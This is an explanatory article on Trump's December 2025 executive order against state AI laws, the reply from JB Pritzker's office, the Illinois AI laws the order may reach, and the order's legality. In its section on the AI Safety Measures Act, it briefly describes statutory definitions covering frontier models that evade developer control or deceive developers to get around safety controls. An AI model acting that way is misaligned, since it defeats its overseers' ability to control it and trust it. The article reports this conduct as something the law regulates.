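# JB Pritzker's criticism of Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

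## What the order does and how Pritzker's office answered it

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", to limit state regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). The order instructs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold some federal money from states that have them. At the signing, Trump and his AI adviser singled out California, New York and Illinois. Illinois's Democratic governor, JB Pritzker, had signed several AI laws. Within days of the order, a spokesperson for Pritzker called it "unlawful" and "a blatant federal overreach".

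An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal departments and agencies. It binds them as long as it stays within the powers the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president. It does not bind state legislatures and cannot repeal state laws. Under preemption, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it or enters a field the federal law occupies. Congress makes such laws, and agencies can sometimes preempt state laws through regulations that Congress has authorised. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025), pointed out that a president has no authority to override state laws automatically, which is why the order relies on other presidential powers.

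Republicans first tried to limit state AI laws through Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a pause on such laws, which supporters had attached to a budget bill. Early in December Trump officials and Republican lawmakers failed to get similar language into the annual defence bill, and the White House then turned to an executive order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. A draft of the order had already leaked on 20 November, and the White House apparently paused it while Congress reconsidered the question, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). On 8 December Trump announced on Truth Social that there "must be only One Rulebook", a post that LexisNexis reproduced in *Will Trump's Executive Order Stifle State Efforts to Regulate AI?* (2025). He signed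 the order three days later.

### What the text requires

The order, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains no rules for AI companies. Section 2 makes it US policy to sustain the country's "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". That framework did not exist when Trump signed the order, and only Congress could create most of it. In the meantime, Sections 3 to 7 direct agencies to act against state laws.

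Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department unit whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The Task Force targets laws inconsistent with the policy in section 2, but to win it must show that a law is unlawful, not just burdensome. Under the order, it can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason in the Attorney General's judgment. The Task Force consults four White House officials on which laws to challenge, including the special adviser for AI and crypto, then the venture capitalist David Sacks.

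Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues at the law firm Jenner & Block (2025) put the deadline at 11 March 2026 in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The evaluation must identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the section 2 policy, and laws that Commerce thinks the Task Force should take up. The order does not define "onerous" further, but Commerce must at least list laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs", and laws that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The department has considerable discretion beyond that minimum. It may also name state laws that it thinks promote innovation.

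Section 5 ties state AI laws to funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion federal grant programme created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet access. Within the same 90 days, Commerce had to issue a notice making states with onerous AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, meaning money left for uses other than building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The notice also had to explain how a fragmented set of state AI rules threatens broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that depend on fast networks. That requirement looks like an attempt to tie the penalty to the purpose of the grant, though the connection is far from obvious for a law about, say, job interviews.

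Section 5 also reaches beyond broadband funding, requiring every federal department and agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it may attach an AI condition to them. Discretionary grants are those where officials have some choice over who gets the money and on what terms. A state without a conflicting AI law would meet the condition by not passing one. A state that already has such a law could keep it on the books but would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

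All of this can take effect without a court ruling. If Commerce lists an Illinois law as onerous, the order makes the state ineligible for non-deployment funds, as far as federal law permits, whether or not the law is valid. If the Task Force sues over a law that Commerce never lists, an agency that has adopted the grant condition could still count the law against Illinois while the case is pending, because section 5 also covers laws "challenged" under section 3. Legislators weighing a new AI bill would have to consider the possible loss of funds even if they expected to win in court. Legal experts whom Northey and Clark (2025) interviewed for *Trump goes to war with states over AI* thought the threat alone could reduce states' interest in legislating.

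Sections 6 and 7 are meant to produce federal rules that could preempt state ones without a new act of Congress. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It has 90 days to do so after Commerce publishes the section 4 list, so a late list pushes back the FCC's deadline.

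The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency, must issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices applies to AI. The order's theory is that if a state law makes a company change a true output into a false one, the company deceives its customers by obeying. Federal law forbids that deception, so the state law must give way. The order's example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which Trump says "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal treatment of protected groups, or unequal effects on them. The theory covers only laws that actually require a false output, so it matters that Trump says only that the Colorado law "may" do so. A rule that merely makes an employer tell applicants about its use of AI does not require false outputs.

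Finally, section 8 assigns Sacks and the president's science and technology assistant to draft a legislative recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. Under section 8(b), the recommendation may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure (except general permitting reforms), a state's own purchase and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined".

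Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, counted this carve-out among the main changes from the November draft. As worded, it limits only "the legislative recommendation." Sections 3, 4 and 5 contain no exemption for child safety, so the Task Force could sue over a child-safety law, Commerce could list one as onerous, and an agency could hold it against a state that applied for a grant. Klapper and colleagues likewise found no explicit promise that the Attorney General or the agencies would spare such laws. The order's opening section does state that a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship and respect copyright, but those are aims for a future statute. Axios, in *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025), described the order as putting off these subjects.

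Sacks did make the promise at the signing, saying "Kid safety, we're going to protect" and adding that the administration would push back on "the most onerous examples" of state regulation (Michigan Public, 2025). This is decent evidence of what the White House intended in December 2025, but a state could not hold the White House to it. Section 9 provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, and a spoken assurance carries even less legal weight than the order.

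### The administration's reasons

Trump's case for the order rests mainly on the prospect of fifty states producing fifty sets of requirements, which section 1 describes as hardest on start-ups. This argument has some merit, since a large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over many customers, while a firm of ten people may have to hire a lawyer before it has any customers. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds that the strictest states should not set AI policy for the whole country. A company that sells one product nationwide may well build it to satisfy its most demanding regulator, which voters in other states did not choose. Section 1 also accuses some states of requiring "ideological bias" in models and of regulating beyond their borders.

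Sacks said at the signing that state legislatures had more than 1,000 AI bills before them and that more than 100 had passed, with "25% of them" in California, New York and Illinois. The 25% most naturally refers to laws that had passed, although Northey and Clark applied a similar fraction to bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures had counted about 100 new laws in 38 states by July 2025. If a quarter of those were in the three states, they averaged about eight laws each, compared with about two in each of the other 35. By this measure, Illinois was among the more active states, which gave the administration a reason to mention it.

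The figure of 1,000 bills is a weaker measure of the burden on start-ups than the number of laws, because most bills die in committee. The November draft cited the figure, which Hendrix called "much repeated but disputed". The final order left it out, but the fact sheet kept it. Even the number of laws doesn't show how much each one requires. According to the International Association of Privacy Professionals, a trade body cited in an Associated Press report in the Salina Post (2025), only Colorado, California, Utah and Texas had passed laws setting some rules for AI across the private sector. Illinois's laws dealt with particular uses, such as therapy and hiring, and a developer could ignore many of them unless it sold into those markets.

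Trump also pointed to China, telling reporters that it "is unified because they have one vote, that's President Xi". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the contest "pass/fail". The Center Square, in *Trump outlines AI order, calls Pritzker 'totally unreasonable'*, reported Trump's view that the AI race would probably have only one winner. If that is right, even a modest delay from state rules could have serious consequences. But the argument holds only if state laws were slowing American developers, and section 1 of the order offers no evidence of that beyond asserting that excessive state regulation "thwarts" the effort. It also credits the administration's policies with trillions of dollars of investment, made while states were passing those laws.

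In remarks that Fischler reported in *Trump signs order to block states from regulating AI*, Trump said developers needed "one source of approval or disapproval" and could not go to fifty. Trump said they could not go to California, New York or "various other places, like Illinois, with Pritzker", and called Pritzker "a totally unreasonable person". The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025), lists Pritzker among the people Trump referred to. In the passage that reporters quoted, Trump did not name an Illinois law or explain what was unreasonable about the governor. The order does not set up a central source of approval, and the only state law it mentions is Colorado's.

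### The reply from Illinois

A Pritzker spokesperson responded in a statement to Capitol News Illinois, a nonprofit news service that covers state government. IPM Newsroom carried the story as *Illinois leaders 'won't back down' following Trump's order limiting AI regulation*. The spokesperson called the order "unlawful" and "a blatant federal overreach". The governor's office called the threat to broadband money "reckless" and said the move "doesn't protect anyone but the wealthy". The spokesperson said Illinois was taking "responsible, bipartisan steps to ensure artificial intelligence is integrated safely and ethically" at a time when generative AI was spreading misinformation and raising worries about mental health. The spokesperson also said the state would keep advancing "common-sense" policies, a phrase the White House fact sheet uses for its own approach.

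In the published excerpts, the spokesperson does not say which law or constitutional provision the order breaks. The offices of the governor and of Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul, who would defend the state's laws in court, both told Capitol News Illinois that they were still reviewing the order and considering their next steps. The spokesperson therefore called the order "unlawful" before the governor's office had finished its review, though that doesn't make the claim wrong. Others were already making the full case for "overreach", arguing that Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws and the president was now seeking much the same result without it. Lyrissa Lidsky, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Florida, told Northey and Clark that the order was "usurping the legislative role".

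Daniel Didech, a Democratic state representative who has sponsored AI bills, was more specific about federal funding than the governor's office. In a statement posted in *Illinois legislator vows that state 'won't be bullied' by Trump executive order* (Miller, 2025), he objected that the order threatened "statutorily guaranteed federal funds" and so unlawfully punished states for acting where the federal government had not. Capitol News Illinois described the threat as a plan to explore whether rural broadband funding "can be withheld". The order goes further by requiring the Commerce notice to make the listed states ineligible, but only for non-deployment funds. Calling section 5 as a whole reckless is easier to defend than calling the broadband clause alone reckless, because the section also includes a review of discretionary grants across the government.

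The line about the wealthy is the statement's weakest argument. It does not answer the administration's claim that a patchwork of state laws hurts start-ups most, and a small AI company is not obviously one of "the wealthy". The line fits better with what other Illinois Democrats were saying about who had shaped the order. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen told Capitol News Illinois that very rich people had "directly influenced" Trump's decision. Capitol News Illinois also reported in that story that Sacks had been criticized for using his White House post to advance the investments of his firm, Craft Ventures.

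The statement also left open whether Illinois would accept a national standard if Congress wrote one. Didech, however, thought that many aspects of AI regulation belonged at the federal level, but that the order was the wrong way to establish federal regulation.

All of these statements came from Pritzker's office. No statement about the order by Pritzker himself is known from December 2025. Miller's collection of Illinois reactions on 12 December includes Didech and another state representative, Abdelnasser Rashid, but not the governor. The Capitol News Illinois story, which WTTW News ran on 16 December as *Illinois Leaders 'Won't Back Down' Following Trump's Order Limiting AI Regulation* (2025), quotes only the spokesperson. By September 2026 Pritzker was speaking personally about federal inaction on AI. "Congress and the White House need to treat AI risks with urgency," he said in a statement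 that Armentrout reported in *Pritzker assembling Illinois Artificial Intelligence Cabinet to assess possible AI threats*. He also said that in the meantime "Illinois won't wait".

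## The Illinois laws exposed to the order

The order names no Illinois law. The only state statute it criticises is Colorado's, which the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies as Senate Bill 24-205. Any claim that a particular Illinois law is exposed is therefore an inference from the order's criteria. The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws, due by 11 March 2026, could have settled the question, but in June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, reported that Commerce had still published neither the list nor the notice on broadband money.

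The order requires the Commerce Department to list state laws that force changes to truthful AI outputs or may compel unconstitutional disclosures, and it allows the department to add others. In December 2025, Capitol News Illinois listed state laws that the order might target, covering therapy, hiring, community college teaching, digital likeness and child abuse images. Of these, only the hiring law fits the criteria for mandatory listing at all closely.

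The order also does not define "State AI law", so Commerce could look beyond that list. Ryan Thompson, a Hogan Lovells lawyer who advises companies on AI, told S&P Global Market Intelligence that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act and Colorado's law were among the most likely targets (*Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws*, 2026). Illinois passed its act in 2008 to control how companies collect fingerprints and face scans. It was not written with AI in mind, but it matters to anyone who builds or uses facial recognition.

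### The laws with the weakest fit

House Bill 4623 is probably the safest of these laws because it punishes individuals and does not require developers to disclose anything. The White House had also said it would leave child safety alone, although the order does not bind it to that. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul's Legislation on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents it as a clarification that the state's child pornography laws apply to AI-generated images and videos. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 4623*, the bill extended the definition of child pornography to images manipulated so that a real child appears to take part in sexual activity. It also created two offences, one for obscene depictions of a "purported child" and one for sharing sexually explicit digitised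 images of people without their consent. Lawmakers narrowed the purported-child offence by removing cartoons and the act of generating such an image. The House then passed the bill 113–0 and the Senate 58–0.

House Bill 1859, in force since 1 January 2026, is almost as far from meeting the criteria. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201* requires a qualified person to teach each community college course and forbids a course to use AI, in place of that person, "as the sole source of instruction". Teachers may still use AI to supplement their courses. To list this staffing rule for public colleges, Commerce would have to argue that requiring a human teacher obstructs American AI dominance.

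Two laws protect people against digital copies of themselves. One of them, House Bill 4762, the *Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act*, makes a contract clause unenforceable if three conditions are all met: the clause lets someone use a digital replica in place of work the person would have done in person, it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the person had neither a lawyer negotiating the licence nor a union agreement covering replicas. The Illinois General Assembly dates the law from 9 August 2024.

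House Bill 4875, in force since 1 January 2025, bans distributing a recording or video knowing that it contains an unauthorised digital replica. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0836*, the ban protects any individual, living or dead, whether or not they ever made money from their identity. It exempts news, satire and criticism, and it shields hosting services that do not know about a replica or remove it promptly once they learn of it. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored both bills in the Senate, told Capitol News Illinois that they were narrower than she had hoped and that "regular folks" deserved protection too, but the ban is broader than that remark suggests.

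The truthful-outputs criterion fits neither likeness law well, because both restrict convincing recordings of performances that never took place. House Bill 4875 also says it must not be read in a way inconsistent with federal law, which would make a preemption suit harder to win. A distributor could still argue that the ban restricts free speech, and the Task Force may sue on any ground the Attorney General accepts. But the order's disclosure criterion covers only speech that a state compels.

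### Therapy: a narrower ban than reported

House Bill 1806, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, has been in force since 1 August 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly. It expressly permits therapists to use AI to schedule appointments, process insurance claims, keep client records (including therapy notes) and analyse anonymised data, as long as they take full responsibility for the results. If the tool works with a recorded or transcribed session, the therapist must tell the patient in writing what the AI is for and obtain specific consent. Ticking a general terms-of-use box is not enough. News accounts have simplified this law more than any of the others. Capitol News Illinois, for example, described it as prohibiting licensed mental health professionals from using AI in therapy.

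The law bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. No person or company may offer therapy to the Illinois public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation. The law does not cover religious counselling, peer support, or self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

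The provision on companies creates most of the exposure. It bars developers, wherever they are based, from selling a chatbot as a therapist in Illinois, and the administration could call that onerous and a burden on interstate commerce. The order's mandatory criteria fit the law less well. The law forbids a system to report a patient's emotions, which suppresses an output but does not make the system give a false one. The written notice to patients is a compelled disclosure, though a short and factual one. State Representative Bob Morgan introduced the bill after learning that patients of online counselling services had been talking to chatbots without knowing it, so the state has a consumer-protection reason for requiring the notice.

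### House Bill 3773, step by step

House Bill 3773 amends the Illinois Human Rights Act and took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, an employer commits a civil rights violation by using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" on the basis of a protected class. The rule covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and the terms of employment. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class, and must notify employees that they use AI for these purposes. The state's Department of Human Rights is responsible for writing rules on when and how to give that notice. The administration's point about start-ups has some force because the law has no general exemption for small firms and applies to employers with as few as one employee in Illinois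 for 20 weeks of the year.

Suppose an Illinois warehouse company uses an AI tool to rank its staff for promotion by how long each is likely to stay. The tool has learned from past records that people with long commutes leave sooner, so it ranks them lower. Most of the company's long-distance commuters are Black, so Black employees get fewer promotions, even if the predictions are accurate on average and nobody at the company intended harm. The company could be liable under House Bill 3773. It could ask the vendor to remove the commuting data or adjust the scores, or it could stop using the tool.

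Commerce would start from the adjusted scores. It could say that the original ranking was a truthful output and that Illinois had pushed the company into altering it. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), noted that the order describes laws against algorithmic discrimination this way. Illinois would answer that the statute regulates the employer's conduct and requires nothing of the model. The company can leave the model as it is and promote people on some other basis. It is also odd to call a forecast that a worker will stay or leave "truthful" before anyone knows the outcome. The criterion fits a law that makes a chatbot misstate a fact much better than it fits this one. But Commerce decides which laws to list, and no judge has to agree at that stage.

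Commerce could also object to the notice requirement because it compels employers, as deployers of AI, to disclose information, but that argument looks weak. The Human Rights Act already requires employers to post or publish a notice of workers' rights, and a statement that the company uses AI in promotions is hardly more intrusive.

The comparison with Colorado makes a listing more plausible. The order criticizes Colorado's law over "differential treatment or impact", and Illinois's phrase "has the effect of" also refers to results. In a note reproduced in SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, the law firm Mayer Brown read the Illinois wording as covering outcomes regardless of intent, and pointed out that its broad definition of AI lacks the exemptions in Colorado's law. Colorado's law requires "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to JD Supra's *March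 2026*. A company could presumably meet that standard and still produce unequal results, but the Illinois text contains no reasonable-care defence.

In other respects, the Illinois law requires much less than Colorado's. House Bill 3773 applies only to employers and employment, and does not require a bias audit or an impact assessment. ZwillGen expected requirements for bias testing, impact assessments and transparency to be among Commerce's likely targets. An official who objected to Colorado's law because it addresses unequal results would have to object to the Illinois law too, but if the objection were mainly to compliance costs, there would be little to object to in House Bill 3773 besides the notice requirement.

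If Commerce listed the law, it could also refer it to the AI Litigation Task Force. The Task Force does not need a referral, but a published federal finding would identify a law for it to challenge. The Justice Department would then have to sue in federal court to block enforcement. It might argue that the law burdens companies that hire across state lines, or that a federal ban on deceptive practices overrides the state law. Until a judge agreed, the warehouse company would still have to obey Illinois law. Thompson advised companies to keep complying with a state law "until you see an injunction by a district court".

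Illinois could lose BEAD non-deployment funds sooner, because that depends on the listing, not on a lawsuit. In March 2026, S&P Global Market Intelligence put those funds at about $21 billion nationally, roughly half the programme, and reported that state lawmakers estimated most states would have hundreds of millions of dollars available. If Illinois also accepted the order's condition on a discretionary grant, the Department of Human Rights would presumably have to set aside a complaint from one of the warehouse workers until the grant period ended.

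### The AI Safety Measures Act

Illinois passed its most ambitious AI law, Senate Bill 315, after the order. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2026, after an amendment replaced its entire original text, and the General Assembly completed passage on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) observed in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois enacted the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers.

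The act concerns frontier models, general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The act does not apply to a hospital or employer that only uses one of these models.

The duties centre on "catastrophic risk". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human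 oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) gave the property-damage threshold as $1 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces these risks. It must review the framework every year and publicly explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state emergency management agency summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months.

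All frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, must report a "critical safety incident" to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. California allows 15 days for an ordinary report, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

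Annual audits are the act's main innovation. A large developer must hire an outside auditor to examine whether it has substantially complied with the framework and transparency rules, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A first violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. A first fine is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent. A smaller frontier developer also breaks the law if it fails to report an incident, but the main penalty section does not apply to it.

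The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, large developers must file ownership and contact details with the state, and the incident-reporting rule has no later start date. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, which Dougherty mistakenly gave as the act's effective date.

### Why its disclosure rules matter

The act does not dictate a model's outputs, so the truthful-outputs criterion is largely irrelevant. The disclosure criterion is more relevant, because most of the act requires developers to publish or report information, and the order requires Commerce to list laws that "may compel" disclosures in a manner that would violate the First Amendment. A developer could argue that its assessment of catastrophic risk is a contested opinion, unlike a list of ingredients, and that a state cannot force it to publish one. Illinois could reply that companies write their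 own frameworks, may redact trade secrets and security information, and face no penalty for reasonable statements made in good faith. This defence is respectable, but the word "may" lets Commerce list the act before any court has considered it.

Washington's delay in publishing the list of state laws increased the risk that it would include an act Pritzker signed in July. The order calls for an evaluation of "existing" state laws, so a list published on time in March could not have included that act.

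Supporters of the order disagreed about which state laws it should target. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs Trump's policy, distinguished protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". That distinction puts House Bill 3773 in more danger than the AI Safety Measures Act. But S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that in February 2026 two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, urged the Commerce Department to list New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act is partly modeled on that law and adds annual audits, so it would be hard to call New York's law onerous without saying the same of Illinois's.

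Illinois lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if the state agency finds it substantially equivalent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois, unlike California and New York, will accept only a federal standard that requires independent audits. A federal standard without that requirement would therefore not displace the Illinois duties unless it validly preempted them.

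### Support and objections

The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, with only Republicans opposed, and the House passed it unanimously. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it was written to regulate, both supported it. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was still well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could lead in "advancing aligned frameworks". The companies' support makes it harder to argue that the act would severely harm the leading developers. It is weaker evidence that the act is good policy, since large companies can afford to follow rules that smaller rivals find expensive.

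Reed (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* that critics saw new barriers for start-ups in the act. Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, singled out the audits and called everything else in the act "defensible". The revenue threshold addresses much of the complaint, because a start-up with $20 million in sales and no large affiliate does not need an auditor. It would need one if its revenue passed $500 million while it was training frontier models, but by then it could probably afford one.

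TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, had a better objection. Its representative Ninia Linero told a committee on 20 May that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but frontier AI safety has no settled body of such standards. Latham & Watkins, a law firm advising companies on how to comply, expected a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits.

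The sponsors replied in more general terms. Edly-Allen said Illinois was "not willing to wait for Congress to act". Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which governments had made safer without banning them. He also said the harms were not theoretical, citing what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. These are reasons to regulate AI, but they do not specify what standard an auditor should apply. It is also unclear whether a shooting merely inspired by a chatbot would meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

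Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, partly answered TechNet by explaining that the auditor checks whether a company is complying with its own safety framework. That task is narrower and less subjective than judging whether a model is safe. Wisor acknowledged that this is also a limitation, because a company could follow its framework fully and still release something dangerous. The 2028 start date leaves some time to develop standards, but the act does not guarantee that anyone will develop them.

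The act also prevents Illinois cities from writing their own frontier-model rules. The state constitution gives larger municipalities "home rule", a broad power to legislate on local affairs, but lets the legislature withdraw it on particular subjects. The act reserves only "artificial intelligence frontier models" to the state, although Davis Wright Tremaine described it as barring local regulation of AI in general. Chicago could not impose its own audit on OpenAI, for example, but this clause would not stop it from setting rules for the AI tools its police department buys. Illinois has therefore accepted the administration's argument against a patchwork of rules for frontier models within its own borders, though it did so by statute.

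## Is the order unlawful? The lawsuits and the funding threat

Pritzker's office called the order "unlawful" but did not publish a legal argument. Others have argued that a president alone cannot override state law, that state AI laws do not breach the constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce, and that the executive cannot attach conditions that Congress did not authorise to federal money. These arguments apply to different parts of the order, so a court could, for example, strike down the broadband clause and leave the AI Litigation Task Force in place.

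### Can a president override state law?

State Representative Abdelnasser Rashid accused Trump of "trampling on our Constitutional separation of powers" in a statement Miller published the day after the signing. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) gives the reasoning for this kind of objection. Neither the Constitution nor Congress has given the president power to preempt state AI rules, so the Justice Department cannot ask a judge to enforce the order against Illinois. The department must instead find a federal statute or constitutional provision that the state law violates.

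The administration can accept nearly all of this, because the order declares no state law void and only directs federal lawyers and agencies. Presidents often tell the Attorney General which kinds of case to pursue, and a judge would decide each case on ordinary legal grounds. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the memo that set up the Task Force on 9 January, repeats the order's grounds for suing and adds none. "Unlawful" is therefore a poor description of section 3, because the Task Force will lose if it sues on a bad theory but will not have broken the law by suing.

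The objection has more force against the sections on the FCC and the FTC, because an agency can preempt state law only as far as Congress has authorised it to. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* cites a 2016 appeals court decision that threw out federal efforts to override North Carolina and Tennessee laws restricting city-owned broadband networks. Broadband is central to the FCC's work, and a rule about what AI developers must disclose would be much further from it. As the Brennan Center noted, the Supreme Court has also ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The FCC would therefore have to persuade a court that its reading was the best one. An FTC policy statement would carry even less weight, because it only states how the agency interprets existing law.

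The Brennan Center was too confident about the state laws themselves. It thought virtually all of them were probably legally sound, partly because the ones technology companies had not challenged had "so far survived industry lawyers' scrutiny". But a company has little reason to pay for a lawsuit long before a law takes effect. Colorado's law was still far from taking effect in December 2025, and a company sued over it four months later.

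### Pork, AI models and interstate commerce

Two days before the signing, Sacks suggested on X that the federal government could override state AI laws because it has the power to regulate interstate commerce. Congress has that power but had not passed a law overriding them. Without a statute, the Task Force must rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a court-made rule that bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening trade between states. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, answered that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time" and that the Supreme Court "just recently said it was fine", according to Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025).

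Bergmayer was citing *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small for them to turn around in. The state raises very few pigs, so nearly all the cost of new barns fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers admitted that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike, but argued that a state may not pass a law that in practice controls business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected such a general rule.

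The producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that applies evenhandedly is still invalid if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost this argument by only 5 to 4, and the five gave different reasons. Some thought that judges could not weigh farmers' costs against animal welfare, and some thought the producers had not alleged a large enough burden. Six of the nine justices still accepted the *Pike* test.

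Bergmayer is therefore right about the general rule, though "fine" is too strong for every AI law. A state still cannot favour its own companies or directly regulate a deal between outsiders who have no connection with it, and a company can still bring a *Pike* claim. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included one in its suit against Colorado. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI objected that the law covered any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever it was built, and that xAI might have to retrain its models for the whole country in return for speculative local benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) had made a similar argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They would let states police harmful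 uses of AI within their borders and leave the national market to Congress, even when Congress does nothing.

An AI developer has a better claim than a pig farmer in one way. The farmer can keep some sows in larger pens for California and sell the rest elsewhere, but a developer cannot easily train a second model for Colorado. Many state duties do not affect training, though. Illinois's House Bill 3773 governs how employers treat people who work in Illinois, and an employer can stop using a tool there without changing it anywhere else. The AI Safety Measures Act is more vulnerable to challenge because it requires reports on models that companies mostly build and use in other states. But writing reports and paying an auditor is a much smaller burden than retraining a model, and a court would weigh that burden against the benefit of protection from mass-casualty accidents. A *Pike* challenge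 to the act would probably fail, though it would not be hopeless.

### Conditions on federal money

Didech objected to the order's weakest point, its threat against "statutorily guaranteed federal funds". The Brennan Center agreed that the administration cannot unilaterally change the funding terms Congress has set.

The Supreme Court's main test for spending conditions comes from *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5% of federal highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Court upheld the condition. Under the test, the spending must serve the general welfare, and Congress must state any condition unambiguously, so that a state knows what it is accepting. The condition must also relate to the purpose of the programme (safe travel, in that case), and it cannot make a state violate the Constitution. Finally, the financial pressure cannot amount to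 compulsion, and in *Dole* the state stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget.

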